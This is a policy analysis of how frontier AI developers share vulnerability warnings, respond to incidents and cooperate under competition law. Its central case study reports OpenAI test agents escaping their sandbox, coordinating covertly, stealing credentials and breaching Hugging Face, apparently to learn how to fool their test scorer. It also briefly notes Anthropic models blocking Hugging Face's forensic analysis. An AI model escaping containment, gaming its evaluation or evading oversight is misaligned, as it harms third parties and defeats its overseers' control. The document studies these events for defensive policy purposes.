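Suppose Anthropic finds a sequence of questions that makes Claude explain how to attack a power station, and suspects it also works on Google's Gemini. Anthropic has several reasons not to tell Google, and each calls for a different rule.

The details might reveal how Anthropic trains its models or filters their answers. The Forum's limits on use address this only if Anthropic trusts Google to obey them. Anthropic can reduce the risk by sending the questions without explaining why they work. Google could then test Gemini and develop its own fix, though this might take longer.

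Lawyers may worry more about the written record a warning creates. If Anthropic warned Google about a flaw in March and someone exploited it in June, a victim could use the warning to show that Anthropic had known about the danger. Google couldn't claim ignorance either, because it had received the warning. A company with a cautious legal department might prefer not to send or receive such warnings.

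The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 legally protects companies that share signs of a cyberattack, known as threat indicators, but this protection has been unreliable. Congress let the law lapse in September 2025, and some companies would not say whether they would keep sharing without it, according to FDD (2026). Congress then extended it only to the end of January 2026. In April, FDD was still calling for a long-term renewal and for an amendment to explicitly cover AI companies' cooperation. A law about cyberattacks easily covers a hacker's internet address but may not cover information about a model's knowledge of virology.

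Anthropic might also fear that a regulator would punish it for what it disclosed. The Forum argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme creates a duty to report to the government. It keeps its own channel separate and takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. This separation probably makes engineers more candid, but six companies could then know about a serious danger while the government doesn't. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed that developers report risks both to one another and to the government. A law could serve both aims by barring regulators from penalising a company over a voluntary warning, while still requiring it to report any accident that followed.

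Journalists or competitors may be able to use public-records laws to obtain warnings that developers voluntarily give the government. Meserole asked for clear guidance on when this could happen.

Embarrassment is one of these reasons, and anonymous reporting can help with it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and treats anonymity as one of the main choices. It also covers the reporting of near misses, which teach engineers a great deal but are easy to keep quiet about because nobody was hurt. However, anonymity is hard to preserve among six developers, because a warning about a model that can work alone for several days might have only two possible authors.

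Finally, a warning saves a competitor money. Anthropic may accept this if it expects Google to send warnings in return, but a member that receives 100 warnings and sends none is free riding. The Forum could stop warning such a member, but that would leave the member's customers with unfixed flaws, and attackers would know which developer to target. It would be safer to keep sending the warnings and rely on peer pressure, as INPO does, by showing every chief executive a list of who had contributed.

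### A wider information-sharing centre

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects warnings about cyberattacks from its members and passes them on. Health-ISAC, for example, sends alerts to healthcare organisations and compiles daily reports from public sources, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*. A hospital that warns another about a hacker usually reveals nothing about how it treats patients, so it loses less by sharing than an AI developer would by describing a flaw in its main product.

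In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC devoted to AI. Several other channels already carry some of the same information:

| Channel | What it carries | Who takes part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws in frontier models, threats to them and their dangerous capabilities | Six developers | Operating, with little public record |
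| Health-ISAC | Warnings of cyberattacks on healthcare | Healthcare organisations | Operating |
| Gold Eagle | Flaws that AI finds in other software | AI developers, infrastructure companies and government | Launched in July 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | Threats to the security of AI | Government and industry, with details undecided | No launch announced |

The plan made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for creating the AI-ISAC, working with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the White House's cyber office, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, said that talks with industry were continuing and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). CISA's influence over AI policy has looked weaker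 since then. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the administration had left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force.

The White House set up Gold Eagle because advanced models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks reports of these flaws, removes duplicates and helps get repairs to the companies that need them. It can help close a hole that Claude finds in a hospital's database software, but it wasn't built to tell Google about a jailbreak that the hospital finds in Claude, so it doesn't give developers the central exchange they lack. Taking part is voluntary, and questions about liability and confidentiality also remain open. Gold's (2026) *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that the White House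 declined to name the companies involved at launch.

IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres instead of creating one for AI, and Meserole told Congress that building on relationships companies already trust would be faster. IT-ISAC and Meserole both speak for organisations that a new centre might displace, but trust does take years to build, and the AI-ISAC has already been under discussion for more than a year.

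The existing arrangements leave out most of the businesses that use frontier models. The Forum's warnings go to developers, who can repair the model, but a bank or hospital might also want a warning so that it can switch off a feature until the repair is made. An ISAC could send these businesses a short warning without the technical details that developers want to protect. A proposal in August 2026 would go further and make AI an official critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). It would give AI companies access to more federal help.

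For now, a hospital that discovers a security flaw in Claude can tell Anthropic or use a voluntary procedure for AI security that CISA (2025) published in January 2025. If the hospital tells only Anthropic, the Forum's agreement lets Anthropic decide whether to tell Google.

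## Who helps when an AI developer has a serious incident?

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and goes in every direction, so companies can learn about dangers before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting follows a particular event and usually goes one way, from a company to the authorities. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, often before anyone fully understands what happened.

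The Forum expects the affected developer to lead its own response. Outside lawyers, forensic consultants, security contractors and sometimes government agencies may help. The Forum gives rival developers no role in the response, and it doesn't describe any standing agreement for them to lend one another staff or computing power in an emergency. Members can help one another beforehand by sharing warnings, which they can use to prepare response plans. The Forum advises companies to test these plans and get to know outside helpers in advance, and it warns that requiring developers to report an incident doesn't make anyone able to deal with it.

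### How two companies investigated the same attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models were working as agents, able to take long series of actions on a computer by themselves. Some got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI hadn't intended this and didn't know about it for a week.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed or learned what |
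|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, rebuilds it and tells JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw they used |
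| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, announces it without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert about OpenAI's own network leads it to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect their investigations |
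| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The connection came from stolen Hugging Face passwords and access keys. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found them among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had found that name by 17 July, when OpenAI first contacted it, a confidential conversation between the two security teams might have saved three days.

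That would have been too late to prevent the breach, but acting on OpenAI's earlier alerts might have prevented it. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some of those alerts could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team at the company had seen agents using it in May. Even under an agreement among developers, OpenAI couldn't have warned the others about a danger that its own leaders hadn't recognised.

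Hugging Face reported the incident to the police and other law enforcement agencies. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and JFrog, and said it was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used people's accounts. OpenAI's account of its initial response doesn't mention contacting any rival developer. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing public calls for more information about how the models had escaped, which suggests that those executives, at least, hadn't learned enough through private channels.

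### Who supplied people, models and computing power

Hugging Face relied on its own staff and outside forensic specialists. Anthropic's models blocked much of the analysis, so Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimated that this took hours instead of days. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the attacker's data or any stolen credentials to another company. Using Anthropic's models would have required uploading that material, even if Anthropic had lifted its restrictions. An offer of emergency help would therefore be more useful if the victim could run the model privately.

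OpenAI later added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved security teams, and helped with the forensic investigation. But OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun to contain and reconstruct the attack when the two teams connected. OpenAI's help was closer to making amends than to mutual assistance, since its own agents had caused the damage.

OpenAI conducted its own investigation with staff from across the company, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. JFrog helped OpenAI reproduce the flaws and check the repairs. CrowdStrike worked for the lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an investigation's findings confidential if someone sues. Engineers borrowed from Google would be harder to fit into that arrangement, because Google would have its own interest in what they found.

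OpenAI also needed a great deal of computing power. Forlini (2026) reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* that the investigation used 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one hour of work by one specialised AI chip) and that OpenAI's AI tools searched more than 7 billion log entries. Three infrastructure experts put the cost at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, and Forlini thought $7 million was a safe guess. OpenAI may have diverted this computing power from research instead of buying more. A smaller developer might not have had enough to divert, and borrowing some from a rival could have shortened its investigation.

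### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

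METR concluded that the models broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said that they did it to get the test's answers. The difference matters to other developers trying to prevent a similar attack, because hiding the answers wouldn't remove the motive METR identified. However, METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it said were often unreliable, and its data didn't include some of the relevant activity.

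The investigation also had a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says that OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, but that nearly all the records METR reviewed were from 7 July or later. The investigation excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's handling of the incident. The researchers therefore didn't examine why the warnings in May and June failed to stop the tests, though the answer may be the most useful lesson for other developers.

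OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, and it reported that OpenAI hadn't. METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

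METR has since called for independent investigators to get much deeper access, so that they can run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI would be unlikely to give Google that access. Rivals can lend computing power or look for the same flaw in their own systems, but someone who doesn't build competing models should investigate the cause.

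### Who paid

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made two requests of OpenAI instead of suing it. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power, which Hugging Face's community would use to build defences against cyberattacks. OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either request when TechSpot covered them. TechSpot pointed out that publishing the records could reveal how OpenAI's models behave with their safeguards loosened, and that agreeing could set expectations for later incidents.

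The $100 million figure may overstate what OpenAI would spend. Forlini cites a December 2025 report that OpenAI had a 70 percent margin on computing. If Delangue meant $100 million at customer prices and that margin still applied, the computing would cost OpenAI about $30 million to provide. That is still more than four times Forlini's estimate for OpenAI's search of its logs.

Computing power for the community also wouldn't repay Hugging Face for staff time or forensic specialists. Ticong asks in *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* who should pay when one company's experiment creates work for another that never agreed to take part. She advises victims to record their labour and outside costs from the start. Developers could agree in advance that whoever causes an incident will pay these costs, including those of companies outside the agreement. Without such a promise, a company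 like Hugging Face has to negotiate or sue for repayment.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic ran its own investigation and found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done something similar, according to Forlini. She describes the investigation as a response to the breach and doesn't mention a private warning from OpenAI, so public news of the breach may have been enough to prompt it.

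Anthropic could also have warned OpenAI if any of the three cases came before the breach and Anthropic had noticed it at the time. A warning might have led OpenAI's staff to take their own agents' behaviour more seriously. The Forum's sharing agreement already existed, but Anthropic couldn't use it to warn OpenAI because it hadn't noticed the cases.

Outside testers can also be a source of shared risk. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving the British government's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Irregular tests the security of models for several frontier developers. If such a contractor accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet, it may repeat the mistake with every client's models.

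A contractor that runs the same test for several developers may be the first to notice a flaw in it, but confidentiality agreements may stop the contractor from telling anyone except the client whose model escaped. Developers could fix this by writing contracts that require the contractor to tell all its clients about such a flaw within a day, without naming the client whose model exposed it.

### Help before an attack

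Developers can also help one another before anything goes wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would have to pay. It also asked its partners to share what they learned.

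Some of Anthropic's rivals were among the launch partners, which included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Nvidia and CrowdStrike. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI and Meta weren't among the named launch partners.

Google and Microsoft were useful partners because billions of people depend on their browsers, operating systems and cloud services. They could use Mythos Preview to search their own code without learning how Anthropic had trained the model, so access to it is easier to share than an alignment method or an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic also stood to benefit because its partners might become paying customers and its staff use their software.

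But Anthropic chose who got access, and a company that needs help during an attack can't wait to be invited. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's equivalent programme only after it had stopped the intrusion. Developers could approve one another's security teams in advance, along with those of companies that host their models and data. They would then only need to verify a caller's identity during an incident.

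### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made a much broader promise in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the final stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without enough time for safety, so it said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, and suggested that the trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

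This is a promise to help a rival that is succeeding, so a developer whose model had just been stolen would get no help unless it was also about to build AGI. The promise could still make a race less dangerous, because OpenAI would have less reason to cut corners to overtake a leader it expected to assist.

The trigger leaves almost everything to OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI would have to accept that a rival was ahead, was likely to succeed within two years, and had good enough values and safety practices. Its executives could disagree with Anthropic's in good faith about all three, and they would also have a strong financial reason to disagree, particularly as OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing intensely in late 2026, so the promise evidently hasn't changed how OpenAI treats its closest rival.

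Anthropic would probably struggle to enforce the promise in OpenAI's charter in court. A contract normally needs identifiable parties, reasonably definite terms and something given in return. The charter doesn't name a beneficiary, leaves the terms to later agreements and requires nothing in return. Officials who oversee the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, might cite the charter as evidence of the foundation's purpose, but they would find it much harder to make OpenAI's engineers work for Anthropic.

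### What a mutual assistance agreement would need

A workable agreement could be much more modest. If Anthropic discovered that someone had copied the weights of its best unreleased model, its rivals could help even though they couldn't recover the copy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could check whether anyone was running the model on computers they rent out. OpenAI could lend forensic engineers, and every developer could prepare for attacks that use the stolen model.

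The agreement must first define when it applies. Help could arrive days late if Anthropic has to prove that the model has left its network, but its rivals will soon ignore the calls if every strange login counts. It would be better for Anthropic to send an early alert when it sees credible signs of theft, then ask for help once it has good evidence. OpenAI is writing similar rules for its internal response to misbehaving agents. Its planned triggers include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. An alert based on the first two could have gone out before the Hugging Face breach.

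After a theft, Anthropic's head of security should be able to ask rival developers for help without waiting for a board meeting. The request might be for ten engineers for ten days, 500,000 GPU hours and a search of the three companies' clouds. Each rival could have two hours to say what it can spare. A developer should be able to refuse, as utilities can when asked to send crews, because the thieves might attack it next.

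Secrecy rules need to protect Anthropic while still letting the helpers do their work. Anthropic could tell its rivals what the stolen model can do and how to recognise it, but not how it was trained. Borrowed engineers could examine security logs while an outside contractor handled the most sensitive files. The engineers should stay away from competing model development for several months, because they will remember what they have seen. No secrecy rule should stop a helper from warning the government or a hospital about an immediate danger.

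The price of computing power could easily cause a dispute over payment for help. At $2,000 a day each, ten engineers cost $200,000 for ten days. If 500,000 GPU hours cost OpenAI $2 each, the computing costs $1 million. With a 70 percent margin, OpenAI would charge a customer about $3.3 million for it. The $2.3 million difference is more than eleven times the engineers' wages, so the agreement should state whether helpers charge cost or market price. Charging cost would match the utilities' practice, and making Anthropic pay would preserve its reason to protect the next model.

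An OpenAI engineer on loan to Anthropic might also shut down the wrong server and interrupt a hospital's service. Under the utilities' rule, Anthropic would usually be responsible. But the hospital hasn't signed the agreement and could still sue OpenAI. Anthropic would therefore have to promise to cover OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, and OpenAI might want proof that Anthropic could afford to.

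Helpers need a way to leave. If thieves attack OpenAI while its engineers are helping Anthropic, OpenAI should be able to recall them once they have handed over their work and returned Anthropic's data. The stolen copy may remain in use for years, so help could end after 30 days unless both sides renewed it. Anthropic could later leave the wider agreement, but it would still have to pay what it already owed. The helpers would have to keep Anthropic's secrets even after they left.

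## Does competition law allow developers to cooperate on safety?

American competition (antitrust) law probably lets developers warn one another about jailbreaks, pay for research together and lend engineers after an attack. It is much less likely to let them agree to slow down. Customers normally benefit when rivals race to release better products, so an agreement to release them later looks harmful, whatever the companies' reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks between rivals. OpenAI replied that no waiver was needed, and a smaller competitor accused the big companies of forming a cartel.

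### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts don't apply those words literally. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means that no justification is considered. If OpenAI and Google agreed on a subscription price, proving that the price was fair wouldn't help them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm to it.

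Agreements to limit output are usually per se illegal, as price-fixing is. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development the same way.

Losing such a case can be expensive. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so if an illegal delay cost subscribers $500 million, the companies would owe $1.5 billion. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one company, which generally couldn't make the others pay a share unless they had agreed to that beforehand. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

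The fear of a lawsuit can therefore stop companies from doing things a court would eventually allow. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It makes an exception for those that bring real benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave enough of it in the market. EU rules automatically exempt some joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25 percent. In other ways EU law is stricter than US law. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that EU officials don't have to prove a formal agreement,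 because coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough. A private conversation about launch dates could therefore break EU law even if nobody promised anything, and a US waiver wouldn't protect the companies from EU enforcement.

### Sharing a vulnerability

If Anthropic sends Google a jailbreak that also works on Gemini, Google can fix the flaw without either company selling less or charging more. This kind of cooperation carries the least legal risk, and two American policies already support something close to it.

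In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said in a statement that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for properly sharing technical information about cybersecurity threats, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection, providing that sharing threat indicators for cybersecurity "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

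MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the act would expire again on 11 December 2026. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate hadn't started debating its own version. If the act lapses, a warning from Anthropic to Google won't automatically become illegal, but Anthropic would have to rely on the 2014 statement and the rule of reason, which give it less certainty.

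A warning is riskier under competition law if it contains commercial information. For example, if Anthropic tells Google that its new model can break into a particular kind of server, that helps Google prepare. Adding that the model will launch on 3 March would also help Google plan its own launch, but Anthropic can leave out the date.

Leaving companies out can also raise competition concerns. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave only selected partners early access to its model for finding security flaws. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from an aicentral newsletter critical of such arrangements, cites a ProMarket analysis arguing that the programme could violate Section 1. A security company without access might reasonably complain that its competitors had received a valuable tool. Clear entry conditions that smaller companies can meet would weaken that complaint.

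### Funding research together

If five developers jointly pay for a better test of biological risks, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because the test might not otherwise exist. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which is still in force, guarantees that standard for qualifying joint research. If the companies notify the authorities in time, the Act also limits damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, so in the earlier example they would owe $500 million instead of $1.5 billion.

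Felstead thinks well-drafted AI safety projects could qualify, because the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, testing and exchanges of research information. However, the act excludes agreements that restrict output. The five developers could fund the test under the act, but it wouldn't protect a promise not to release new models until the test was ready.

The five developers should also remain free to do their own research. If they agreed to study only one alignment method and drop their separate projects, they could produce less safety research than before. The arrangement would also look worse if they kept the results from competitors for years, particularly if the results made their products more useful.

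### Adopting a common release standard

A release standard might require a model to pass a cybersecurity test before its developer sells it. Customers could then compare models more easily, and companies would find it harder to hide carelessness. But whoever writes the test can also design it so that particular competitors fail.

If the planned standards body, SAFA, required developers to monitor everything users did with a model, a company that lets people download its model couldn't comply, because users run it on their own computers. The model would fail the standard even if it couldn't help anyone launch an attack. A standard that measured what a model could do, including after someone had removed its safeguards, would give an open model a chance to pass.

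Congress gave standards bodies some protection in 2004. Courts must judge these bodies' standards work under the rule of reason, and the bodies can limit the damages they owe by notifying the authorities. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. A group run by three rivals might struggle to show balance. The law protects the standards body but not the companies taking part, so Google could still face triple damages even if SAFA qualified.

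The companies would face less legal risk if independent experts wrote the standard, SAFA published it with reasons, and each developer decided for itself when to release a model. Punishing outsiders together would be much riskier. For instance, if Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed not to rent computing power to any developer without a SAFA certificate, competition lawyers would call that a group boycott, and courts sometimes condemn boycotts per se.

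### Agreeing to delay training or release

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements, so it doesn't apply if Anthropic decides by itself to postpone a model. If Anthropic and OpenAI promise each other to postpone their models, they have agreed to limit output.

Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and tells the other developers. They then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company merely chooses to take part, the legal risk is low. If they all sign a contract to stop, a court might find the contract illegal per se. A third version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another's work.

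The rules that would make a pause effective are also the ones most likely to create legal risk. For example, OpenAI would want proof that Anthropic had stopped and a penalty if it hadn't, but a plaintiff could use rules providing for these as evidence of an agreement.

The companies would argue that the pause was for safety, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products. A pause after a failed test would also be narrower than a permanent ban on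 bidding. But the engineers kept offering their services, while a pause would stop new products altogether, so a cautious lawyer would probably still advise against pausing.

OpenAI's charter promise to assist a rival has the same problem. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to agree to be helped. Felstead points out that the rival's consent could turn the promise into an illegal agreement to limit output.

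The simplest legal solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross a defined danger threshold. Competitors that all stop at the same time because the law requires it are not conspiring.

### The waiver dispute of September 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he thought this would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

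Altman welcomed federal safety rules but didn't want to wait for an exemption. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the companies didn't need a waiver. He compared their work to airlines' cooperation on safety (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

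Both companies could be right, because they may have been talking about different things. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the talks appeared to be about safety rather than a wider agreement to slow down. OpenAI doesn't need a waiver to tell Google about a flaw, but it would have much more reason to want one before agreeing with Google on when to train its next model.

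FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, objected that AI companies were asking for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he described their requests as "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety cooperation was already legal.

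The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, was more encouraging. He said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked.

The next day, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google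 violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Several executives endorsing an idea doesn't prove that their companies agreed to carry it out. But even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers more nervous about the private safety talks, and if the case survives its early stages, the plaintiffs could demand records of them. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

### What has happened since

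By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei had described a much narrower waiver, for safety conversations.

Congress was already considering a narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI, about cyber and biological threats, and about attempts by Chinese companies to take data. It wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down. Bloomberg's source said the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, which leaves its current status unclear. Congress doesn't appear to have enacted it by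 early December.

Companies are also waiting for general advice on working with competitors. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, then opened an inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace them. The comment period closed in May, and the agencies don't appear to have issued new guidelines. One submission suggested protecting joint research by companies with up to 25 percent of the market. That would offer little protection to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined share is probably well above 25 percent.

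Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department without waiting for new guidelines, and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently expects to challenge it. The letter doesn't bind state officials or private plaintiffs, though a judge may find it persuasive. Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and several suggested such letters or other official guidance. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors.

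On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures. Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

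This approach largely avoids the competition law problem, because a company can delay its own model and ask for a law without making an agreement with a rival. It also leaves rivals free to keep releasing models. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who made the "cartel" accusation, is chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI models and competes with the companies he criticised. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but argued that a few large companies with similar commercial interests shouldn't write them under the protection of a waiver.

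Rules can protect large companies even if nobody intends them to. If complying with a standard costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that brings in $100 million. The smaller company may decide to leave the market.

After Amodei's second essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules to apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece. The article puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks argued that a start-up that adapted a downloadable model above the threshold could have to follow all the same rules as Anthropic. This is an opponent's account of private lobbying, but the concern about where to set the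 threshold is reasonable.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse".

SAFA could answer part of this criticism by letting Cohere and open-model developers join on the same terms as its founders. The new members would also need real influence, which they would lack if the three founders could always outvote them. Publishing the standards and the evidence behind them would let outsiders spot a test that favoured one kind of company. A government agency or independent board could overturn unfair decisions, though the current plan includes no government oversight.

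None of this would make safety free for small companies. Exempting a developer because it is small would be dangerous if its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It would be better to base strict rules on what a model can do and help small developers pay for the tests.

The word "cartel" also goes beyond the public evidence. Competitors form a cartel when they agree to restrain competition, for instance by raising prices or limiting output. Planning a standards body doesn't prove that they have made such an agreement, and Google's recent releases are little evidence that it has agreed to slow down.

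### Why companies can't easily split the cost of a delay

Five developers can split the cost of a $100 million research programme by paying $20 million each, but they can't share a delay in the same way. If OpenAI waited six weeks in Google's place, Google's model would be just as dangerous as before.

An equal delay doesn't cost every company the same amount either. Suppose three companies each delay a new model by six weeks. The leader would have earned an extra $300 million a week from its model, the second company $100 million and the third $20 million. The delay costs them $1.8 billion, $600 million and $120 million, or about $2.5 billion altogether.

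If the companies shared that equally, each would bear $840 million. The second company would pay the leader $240 million, and the third would pay it $720 million. The third company, the smallest, would probably refuse to pay six times its own loss to the company it was trying to catch.

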